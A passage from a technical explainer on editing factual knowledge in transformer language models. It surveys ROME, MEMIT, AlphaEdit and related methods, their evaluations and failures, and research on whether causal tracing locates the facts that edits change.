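Generated text also reflected the edits, though sometimes with errors. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings included Loch Lomond. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, it sometimes described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's output with that of the limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

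### Thousands of facts at once

ROME's formula allows for one new pair. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it by treating new facts in the same way as old ones, as terms in a sum of squared errors. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of M₁ the values they should return, and let R = M₁ − WK₁ be the matrix of residuals. The same derivation as before then gives the change

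Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, to preserve old outputs and memorise new ones. ROME imposes the new pair as a strict condition, whereas MEMIT only tries to come close.

In the hand-worked edit, with C₀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and the single new key (1, 0), MEMIT changes the weight matrix in the same direction as ROME but moves the output by only 40% of the residual. Dividing C₀ by ten raises this to 87%. The scale of C₀ affects MEMIT's edit but not ROME's, because in MEMIT it sets how much weight old facts get relative to new ones.

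MEMIT also spreads the weight changes across several layers, on the reasoning that smaller changes do less damage. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. The method first searches for a vector that would produce the new object if it replaced the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. It assigns layer 3 one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 is assigned all of the rest. It recomputes the activations after each edit, so later layers make up for any shortfall.

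The group tested this with 10,000 CounterFact edits in the same model, comparing it with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

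A model choosing at random between the old and new objects would score 50% on all three measures. ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. With few edits, it generalised better to paraphrases than MEMIT did, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's strict condition. Fine-tuning scored well on efficacy but made the model's generated text highly repetitive.

Some relations were harder to edit than others. Every method tested had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, and for that relation, greater success on paraphrases with MEMIT came with more damage to neighbouring facts.

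### Reversed and implied facts

An edit applies in one direction only. After ROME has changed what follows "The Space Needle is", the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as before, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME attaches the new value to the activations at the end of the subject's name, and a prompt without the name doesn't produce those activations.

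Implied facts are difficult for a similar reason. If Michael Jordan plays baseball, so does the star of the film *Space Jam*, but a question about the film's star doesn't mention Jordan. The model would have to identify him before the edited layer for the edit to affect the answer. Other implied facts are about Jordan by name, such as which team he plays for, but the search for v\* does not optimize for them. Its penalty may even work against them, since it discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Michael Jordan is a", where "basketball player" is a natural continuation.

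*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. Prominent editing methods often failed to make the related changes. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of an edit's possible consequences. Some consequences do follow when the prompt names the subject, as in the Loch Lomond example.

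Some of the difficulty with implied facts remains even when a method doesn't change the weights. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tests editing methods on 11,924 questions that combine edited facts with others. In one case, an edit adds San Francisco and New York to the places where the film *Christine* was shot. The model must then name the places where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were shot, and the correct answer changes from Los Angeles to Los Angeles and San Francisco. Most methods did only modestly well. One of them, MeLLo, supplies the new facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights. It reached 39.5% accuracy with GPT-4o mini and 3.8% with Qwen2.5-3B, so a small model can fail on implied facts even when the new fact is in its prompt. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through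 Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

### Damage from repeated edits

The hand-worked example also shows why edits interfere. After the first edit, (1, 0) returns (3, 1) and (0, 1) returns (−1, 0.5). Suppose a second ROME edit makes (0, 1) return (1, 2.5), so the residual is (2, 2). The row vector is now (−1/2, 1), so the edit also shifts the output for (1, 0) by (−1, −1). The first fact now returns (2, 0) instead of (3, 1). Solving for both facts together would have avoided the conflict, because a 2 × 2 matrix can map these two keys to any two values.

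*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured the effect of making up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one at a time. The neighbourhood score fell continuously under both methods. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME and withstood single destabilising edits better, which fits its softer objective. Its efficacy was lower than ROME's.

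Newer models did no better. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT and a corrected version of ROME to make 1,000 consecutive edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each edit supplied the answer to a real question that the model had got wrong. Afterwards, the models edited with ROME answered 0.1% of these questions correctly, and those edited with MEMIT at most 0.2%. The models also got almost all unrelated questions wrong. Neither method exceeded 12% even on the lenient measures common in earlier work, so the strictness of the test does not explain the poor results.

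In a further test on Llama-3-8b, MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 facts in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%. Its efficacy on GPT-J in 2022 was 98.9%, though much of the gap arises because the two tests define success differently.

### What counts as a correct answer

Yang and colleagues also tested single edits, each on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success of six methods was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% under the usual evaluation. Two methods that store edits in added modules lowered this average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

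Earlier evaluations had made the task easier in several ways. They often used the same bare question for editing and testing. They also used teacher forcing, where the evaluator supplies the correct earlier words of the answer before the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Conrad" wrong, it still receives "Conrad" before predicting "Röntgen". The evaluations also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partial matches.

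To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Cutting off the output made the largest difference for ROME and MEMIT. In the following comparison, the model answered without help, and the figures are the percentages of its answers that another language model judged correct.

| Prompt and end of answer | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, cut at the correct length | 95.4 | 88.6 |
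| Bare question, until the model stops | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| Question with instructions, cut at the correct length | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Question with instructions, until the model stops | 55.6 | 52.9 |

When the edited models continued past the correct length, they typically repeated the answer or added something irrelevant or false. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then added that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is a failure for someone who wants to correct a deployed model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that MLP weights can store a new association, because the model produced the new object first.

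### Protecting the old keys

*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces MEMIT's soft penalty on changing old outputs with a strict constraint. It takes a sample of old keys K₀ and finds the directions orthogonal to all of them, which form the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ. A projection matrix P then restricts an edit Δ to those directions. Since PK₀ = 0, the projected edit ΔP does not change the layer's output for any sampled key. Under this constraint, AlphaEdit fits the new facts while penalising both large changes and interference with earlier edits.

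In the hand-worked example this would allow no edit, because the three old keys cover every direction in the plane. Suppose instead that all the old keys are multiples of (1, 1). The null space is then the direction (1, −1), and without the penalties the edit becomes W′ = [[3, −2], [1, 0]]. The key (1, 0) returns (3, 1), as before, and (1, 1) still returns (1, 1), but the output for (0, 1) changes by the full residual, twice as much as under ROME. Keys outside the sample are not protected, and their outputs can change more than they would under ROME.

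In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original tests with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They confirmed AlphaEdit's main CounterFact scores, including an efficacy above 99% on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B. But the edits lowered the neighbourhood score on Llama3-8B from 89.5% to 69.0%, so in practice the guarantee does not cover every fact an editor would want to keep. They could not reproduce the scores for how well generated text fits the new fact. Their score for unedited GPT-2 XL was also 2.9, compared with 31.9 in 2022, which suggests that the two were measured differently.

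Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed the models' general abilities and made them refuse unsafe requests less reliably. The method's advantage was uneven on newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

One reason for such damage is the text used to estimate C. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moir* that MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually use Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, an open model, once with C estimated from Wikipedia and once with C estimated from the model's pretraining mixture. Using the pretraining mixture raised accuracy from 35.2% to 48.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and from 14.0% to 23.8% on a coding test, but made the edits themselves slightly less successful.

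Moir estimates C from text that the model generates itself, each time starting from one random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of the GSM8K problems with this C, compared with 10.9% when C was estimated from Wikipedia. Moir's developers reported these figures themselves, and the benefit varies by model. Kwon and colleagues combined several tests of OLMo-2-7B's preserved abilities into one score, which fell from 0.91 after 1,000 edits to 0.16 after 5,000, even with C estimated from self-generated text.

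## Why the traced layer does not reliably predict where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal traces to choose the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. This assumes that a fact is easiest to change in the layers where the model recalls it. Averages over many facts fit the assumption, since the early and middle layers have large tracing effects and edits there work well, but they could fit even if tracing and editing were unrelated for every individual fact. Under the assumption, if a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport mainly in layer 5 and the Space Needle's city mainly in layer 18, the best layer to edit should differ too.

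### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on GPT-J, a 28-layer model, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They selected 652 CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly. They traced each one by adding noise, restoring windows of five MLP layers, and recording what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last.

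Their main measure of success is the rewrite score, which divides the gain in the new object's probability by the largest gain possible:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

An edit that raises "baseball" from 2% to 90% scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

The traces peaked in different layers for different facts. Hase and colleagues number layers from 1, so the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J (3 to 8 in the previous section) become 4 to 9. The traces for many facts peaked outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. How many did so depends on the window size, because smaller windows moved the peaks towards both ends of the network. Although many traces peaked elsewhere, ROME reached an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6, its default for this model.

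Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13). If tracing were a good guide, they would have been easier to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

### How much the layer explains

The group fitted regressions across all the layers to predict the rewrite score. The layer ROME had edited explained 94.7% of the variance on its own, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the variance explained by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

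ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variation between layers behind the 94.7% must come from layer 28. An edit there could hardly succeed, because ROME changes the output at the last subject token and there is no later attention layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt. At the other layers, the scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation left to explain.

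The paraphrase scores vary more, so they are a better test. The layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The gain is statistically reliable but too small to help anyone choose a layer.

The result also held for a second set of facts, for a different localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero, for the older GPT-2 XL, and when the group measured tracing effects only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its change. One objection is that tracing might fail because most facts are spread over many layers, so that any edit hits part of the fact. The group tested this on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points for them.

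The best layer to edit also depends on how success is measured. Hase and colleagues let the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much worse the edited model was at predicting them. By this measure, edits to later layers generally did less damage, roughly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely

Causal tracing and ROME differ in their inputs and goals as well as in what they change. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and tries to restore the true object, while ROME starts from an intact subject and inserts a false object. Hase and colleagues designed four further editing tasks to test whether one of these differences explained why tracing did not reliably predict where an edit works.

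The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score explained by the edited layer alone and by the edited layer and the tracing effect together. Fine-tuning here means training the MLP weights of five neighbouring layers, the same number that tracing restores.

| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false object | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
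| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true object less likely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true object more likely | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true object from a noisy subject | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

Tracing added almost nothing to predictions of where an edit would erase a fact, even though erasure is the task where one would most expect location to matter, since removing a fact seems to require finding it first.

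Fact forcing copies causal tracing most closely and is the only task where tracing helped noticeably, by 3.2 points with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input. Amplification, which has the same target object without the noise, showed a weaker relationship, and switching between raising and lowering a probability made no difference. Their explanation makes sense, because fact forcing trains the weights to repair the same damage that restoring an activation repairs. But nobody needs to edit a model so that it answers correctly about a name obscured by noise. Even for this task, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces.

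### Outweighing the old fact

A traced layer might be a poor place to edit because its activations also carry information from earlier layers. But this does not explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds almost no effect.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers supply. Suppose "basketball" and "baseball" are the only possible answers, three MLP layers contribute 1, 2 and 1 to the logit of "basketball", and the logit of "baseball" is zero. Basketball then has a probability of 98%, which falls to 50% when noise removes all three contributions. Restoring the layer that contributes 2 recovers 79% of the loss, and restoring either of the others recovers 48%. Restoring a fourth layer that contributes nothing recovers none of it. If an edit makes any one of the four layers add 8 to baseball's logit, the logits are 8 for baseball and 4 for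 basketball, and baseball has a probability of 98%. The edit works equally well in all four layers, although their tracing effects range from 0 to 79%.

On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use only some of them. Hase and colleagues see a difficulty, because transformer layers are not interchangeable and swapping them badly damages a model. ROME may avoid this problem because its search can find a different output vector for each layer, suited to the layers that follow.

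### Directions the layer does not normally use

An override in a layer that contributes nothing to the fact still needs some way to recognise the subject there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this is possible. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so W_out must map at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space to zero. These dimensions make up its null space, where activity can differ between Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth without changing what the layer adds to the stream.

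Other directions are dormant, meaning that W_out would pass activity along them to the residual stream, but that activity barely varies between the prompts. Neither kind of direction normally affects the answer, but an intervention that links the two can affect it.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

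Suppose the network receives 1, so its hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants it to behave as if it had received 5, which would make them (5, 0, 5). The researcher replaces only the part of the hidden vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks as if the network stored its input along (1, 1, 0), even though neither of the neurons in that direction normally contributes to the output.

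The same thing happened in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find single directions in the MLP activations that changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to another landmark's city, such as Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the null space. Replacing the layer's entire activation also had a negligible effect, so the layer as a whole was not supplying the city.

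A ROME edit can work in almost the same way. It adds a matrix abᵀ to W_out, where b responds to the subject's key and a is the direction of the change in output. For neuron activations x, the edit changes the output by (b · x)a. Makelov and colleagues compare this with leaving the weights alone and changing the activations from x to x − (v · x)v, which changes the output by −(v · x)W_out v. The two changes match if

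- W_out v points in the same direction as a, and
- v · x is close to a fixed negative multiple of b · x.

Adding a vector from the null space of W_out to v changes v · x but not W_out v. A v that meets the first condition, on W_out v, can therefore be adjusted in this way until the second, on v · x, nearly holds.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the activation changes they built this way closely matched the effects of ROME edits. When they removed the null-space part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can thus use activity that identifies the subject but that the layer's original weights discard, and turn it into a new output. This requires only that the subject is still recognisable in the layer's activations and that later layers respond to the new output. Most layers can meet both conditions, which would explain why ROME works in almost all layers except those at the very end.

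Makelov and colleagues also found such directions in GPT-2 small for the task of completing sentences about John and Mary, in an MLP layer that contributed little to the answer. When they replaced that layer's weights with random matrices, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect did not require anything the layer had learned in training. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the layer holds two real signals that normally cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues do not claim to have ruled it out.

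The close match with ROME begins at layer 20, just after both the layer that Meng and colleagues edited (18) and the peak of their MLP traces. The match is therefore better evidence about edits outside the traced region than about edits within it, which might still replace something the layer had stored. The comparison also covered only the rewrite score and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, not whether related facts changed as they should.

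### Strong edits at random places

Researchers often check a localization claim by editing the proposed location and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this check can mislead. They study truthful answers and attention heads rather than facts and MLP layers, but the logic of the check is the same.

Researchers used Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and the selected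 heads scored far better over 16 random draws. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

But the fixed vector was a weak edit. Wang and Veitch next trained the best edit they could find for a given set of heads, optimizing it to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the corresponding weights for all the heads in the model. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads that had seemed useless with the fixed vector. They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five where an edit was equally effective. The classifier had not been especially accurate on any of the five.

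The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model ranked fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may therefore have some special relation to the model's representation of truth, but controlling its answers does not require them.

ROME is more like the trained edit than the fixed vector, because it also searches for an output that produces the desired answer. A successful ROME edit at layer 18 is therefore weak evidence that layer 18 stores the fact, unless equally well-optimised edits fail at other layers. In GPT-J, such edits at other layers mostly succeeded.

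### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made a much narrower claim about location. They argued that a fact depends on a few MLP neurons, usually two to five, which they called knowledge neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined both the method and the claim.

The method gives each neuron a score for a prompt. If w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the activation w, the score is

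α = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ

Here P′ is the derivative of P, and γ scales the activation from zero up to its normal value. With everything else in the formula held fixed, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. The researcher keeps neurons that score highly across many prompts for the same fact.

Dai and colleagues tested their neurons by setting them to zero, which made the correct answer less likely and left other tokens largely unaffected. Given the formula, part of this result seems guaranteed, because silencing the neurons on the prompts used to choose them largely repeats the measurement that selected them. The small effect on other tokens is stronger evidence. The small number of neurons also results from the procedure, at least in the version that Niu and colleagues follow, which adjusts a threshold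 until two to five remain.

Niu and colleagues applied the method to grammar. They used BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, and 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "that" or "those" agrees with its noun. They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Silencing them changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. The method was meant to find knowledge of the world, but it located grammatical number just as easily.

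Niu and colleagues also found that editing knowledge neurons shifts the probabilities of answers but seldom changes which one is most likely, and that the neurons often track superficial cues such as which words occur together. ROME's edits did not carry over reliably to reversed facts, a limit that Meng and colleagues had already noted, or to synonyms, such as "tooth pain" for "toothache". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token expression, and that these patterns do not count as knowledge.

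The grammar result shows that the method is not specific to facts, but the same layers could still hold both facts and grammatical patterns. Failing to reverse a fact would be expected if the memory uses the subject's name as its key. The critique is most convincing against the claim that a handful of neurons contains a fact in a form the model can use in any context. It leaves open whether MLP layers perform a narrower lookup from names to attributes.

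### Editing the lookup stage itself

Tests that check only the model's answer could miss a benefit of editing in the right place. If an edit outweighs the old fact without removing it, the model may still give the old answer when the question is reworded. Earlier researchers had recovered the original answers from edited models by rephrasing the prompt and by reading the residual stream in intermediate layers.

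In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different kind of localization prevents this. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods, which measure effects on the output, tend to favour components that extract an attribute and format it as an answer. They wanted to edit the MLP layers that add the attribute to the subject's representation instead. If an edit changes only the extraction step, the vector at "Jordan" still encodes basketball, and the model may retrieve it by another route when the question has a different format.

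For facts about 1,567 athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the activations at different layers, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose steeply. CounterFact has too many different answers for such classifiers, so they identified the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then looked for the MLP layers that most influenced the answer through those components.

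They fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random. The edits changed sets of 16 or 64 facts, or gave every athlete in one sport a new sport. The tests used the original prompts and multiple-choice questions. To see whether the old facts could be brought back, they also retrained each edited model on the true answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether it recovered the other half.

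Guo and colleagues report that editing the lookup layers made the old answers harder to elicit and slower to return, if they returned at all. The internal activations also reflected the new answer more closely. Editing components chosen by methods that trace the output often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Training all the MLP layers, or a random selection of them, also worked less well than training the lookup layers, so leaving attention unchanged does not by itself explain the benefit.

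These results are compatible with those from GPT-J. Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's own trace predicts the best layer for changing one answer, while Guo and colleagues tested whether editing a stage of processing shared by many facts removes the old answers more thoroughly. Edits at nearly any layer could succeed by the measure of Hase and colleagues, even if edits at some layers leave more of the old fact behind than edits at others. The comparison supports localization of the lookup stage as a whole, without implying that each fact has its own identifiable layer. However, targeting MLP layers does not guarantee removal. Guo and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2024), who targeted MLPs that held traces of unwanted knowledge and found no practical method that removed it.

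### The right token, roughly the right layers

Causal tracing has been a better guide to which token position to edit than to which layer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better on average when it changes the output at the last subject token, where the early traces peak. They add that this result also rests on averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

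In 2026, Park and Jo found a similar pattern in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. They adapted MEMIT to these models, edited 500 CounterFact statements in one batch, and varied the token position and the range of layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token, well at the first subject token, and much less well at positions after the subject.

Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early-to-middle ones. This range only partly overlapped the traced site, so Park and Jo chose the layers for each model by measuring edit success. Traces in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models, even for facts that the models predicted with equal confidence, but this did not prevent successful edits.

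Even at a good location, edits degraded when the new object had several tokens, and far more so in the diffusion models than in the left-to-right ones. A diffusion model might have to complete "Inter Miami" after filling in only one of the two words, and the edit had not been optimised for that case. Including such partly completed answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance without moving the edit.

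### A memory with known addresses

An edit can work where a fact is located if the architecture gives each fact an identifiable place. Yanan Niu (not the Niu of the knowledge neuron critique) studied this in small models trained on artificial facts in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026). The study compared an ordinary transformer, a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and a version of each with an added shared memory. The model consults this memory several times as it processes a question. The memory consists of many small MLPs and a router that selects a few of them for each input.

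The test was whether an edit to one fact carries over to questions that depend on it. In the running example, the edit would change Michael Jordan's team, and the model would then be asked for the city of his team. Niu counted an edit as carrying over only if the model gave the new team's city, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

| Design | Share of two-step questions with the correct new answer |
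|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.00–0.03 |
| Looped transformer | 0.04–0.30 |
| Ordinary transformer with memory | 0.71–0.96 |
| Looped transformer with memory | 0.78–0.92 |

The ranges cover five training runs of each design. The direct edit worked in every run of both designs without a memory, so the differences arose afterwards. The ordinary transformer is another case where an edit changes the targeted answer but almost none of the answers that depend on it. It may have memorised many of the two-step answers separately, since ordinary transformers trained on this task answer correctly for combinations seen in training but fail on new ones.

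In the looped model with a memory, interventions showed that recall of each fact depended mainly on one small MLP in the memory, and disturbing a different one left recall intact. For every fact tested, the model used the same small MLP whether the question asked for the fact directly or needed it as the second step of a longer question. Changing one row of weights there therefore affected both kinds of question. In a test on this design alone, the edit always changed the direct answer and carried over to 98.9% of two-step questions on average.

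Even here, the facts were not fully separated. Edits changed only about 0.1% of the answers to randomly chosen unrelated questions, but 5 to 50% of the answers for other facts that shared the same small MLP. When Niu reduced the memory from 128 of these MLPs to 13, edits carried over less often, though still more often than in the designs without a memory. The experiment does not show that models trained on ordinary text could have such a memory, and Niu does not claim that it does.

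## The stages of recall that can be separated

Researchers have had some success dividing recall into stages that each do the same job for many facts, but tracing and editing have not matched individual facts to their own layers. Guo and colleagues relied on such a division when they edited only the lookup layers. The main experiments supporting that division date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B.

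### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed three stages in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early MLP layers first add many of Jordan's attributes to the vector at the end of his name, a step they call enrichment. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at the last token uses this information to extract the sport from the vector at "Jordan". They tested this account on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using for each model about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

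The first experiment shows at which layers information moves to the last token. Each head in an attention layer assigns weights that sum to one to the positions it can draw on, then computes a weighted sum of linear projections of the vectors there. Geva and colleagues zeroed the last token's weights on chosen positions in a block of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

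Blocking the last token's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the prediction's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the drop had little to do with facts, because these models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When the last token could still attend to the first one, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%, but the relation's effect still peaked in earlier layers than the subject's. The subject's own last token mattered most among the subject tokens. In GPT-2 XL, blocking it typically lowered the probability by 50 to 100%, while the prediction was usually preserved when all the other subject tokens were blocked instead.

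To see what the subject's vector contains, the group multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The group then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a loose measure similar to the one Choe and colleagues used in 2025. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% for the average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at the subject's position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that MLP layers do most of the enrichment in these models.

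For the extraction stage, the group checked whether any attention layer's output at the end of the prompt already had the model's eventual answer as its top token. This was true for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 77% in GPT-J, compared with only 31% and 41% for the MLP layers at the same position. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject cut the 68% to 30%, and blocking attention to the other tokens cut it to 32%, so extraction needs both. It also needs enrichment, since giving the attention layers subject vectors from earlier in the network lowered the rate by up to half. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so the attention layers do more than copy that vector's top-ranked token.

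The roles of MLPs and attention overlap, however. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention stores facts too. Some of these links may be guesses based on the name. In one of their examples, a head connects "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" with Amsterdam, an association that would fit many Dutch names.

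### Reading an attribute with a linear map

If the vector at "Jordan" already contains the sport, the later layers may need only a simple operation to read it. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation could replace them. They write F(s) for the final vector at the last token as a function of the subject's vector s at some middle layer, with the wording of the relation held fixed. Near a particular subject s₀,

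F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

where W is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at s₀. The group computed W and the constant b = F(s₀) − Ws₀ for eight example subjects, averaged them, and used

R(s) = βWs + b

for every other subject. The factor β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the fact that the derivatives underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another.

The group measured faithfulness, which is how often R gives the same first token as the full model. They tested 47 relations, which included word forms and gender stereotypes as well as facts. For 48% of the relations, they found a map that recovered the answers for most subjects. In GPT-J, faithfulness was 78% for the sport an athlete plays, 84% for capital cities and about 44% for occupations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. The group suggests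 that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. The relations were hand-picked, so the 48% isn't an estimate of the share of all facts that a linear map can read. Researchers are still studying which relations a linear map can read, as the title of *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) indicates.

A map might predict the answer from information that the model itself ignores. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. If o is the final vector for one athlete and o′ the final vector for an athlete in another sport, the map implies that adding

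Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

to the first athlete's vector should change the sport. Here W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions in which W has the largest effect. The change made the new sport GPT-J's top prediction in 90% of cases. The average over all relations was 81%, although the group had chosen the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximise this score.

The maps can also distinguish the fact a model has retrieved from the answer it predicts. The group wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts for various relations, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer in 2% of cases. Applying the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first in 54%. Later layers can therefore produce a different answer while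 the subject's vector still encodes the fact.

### Contributions that add up to the answer

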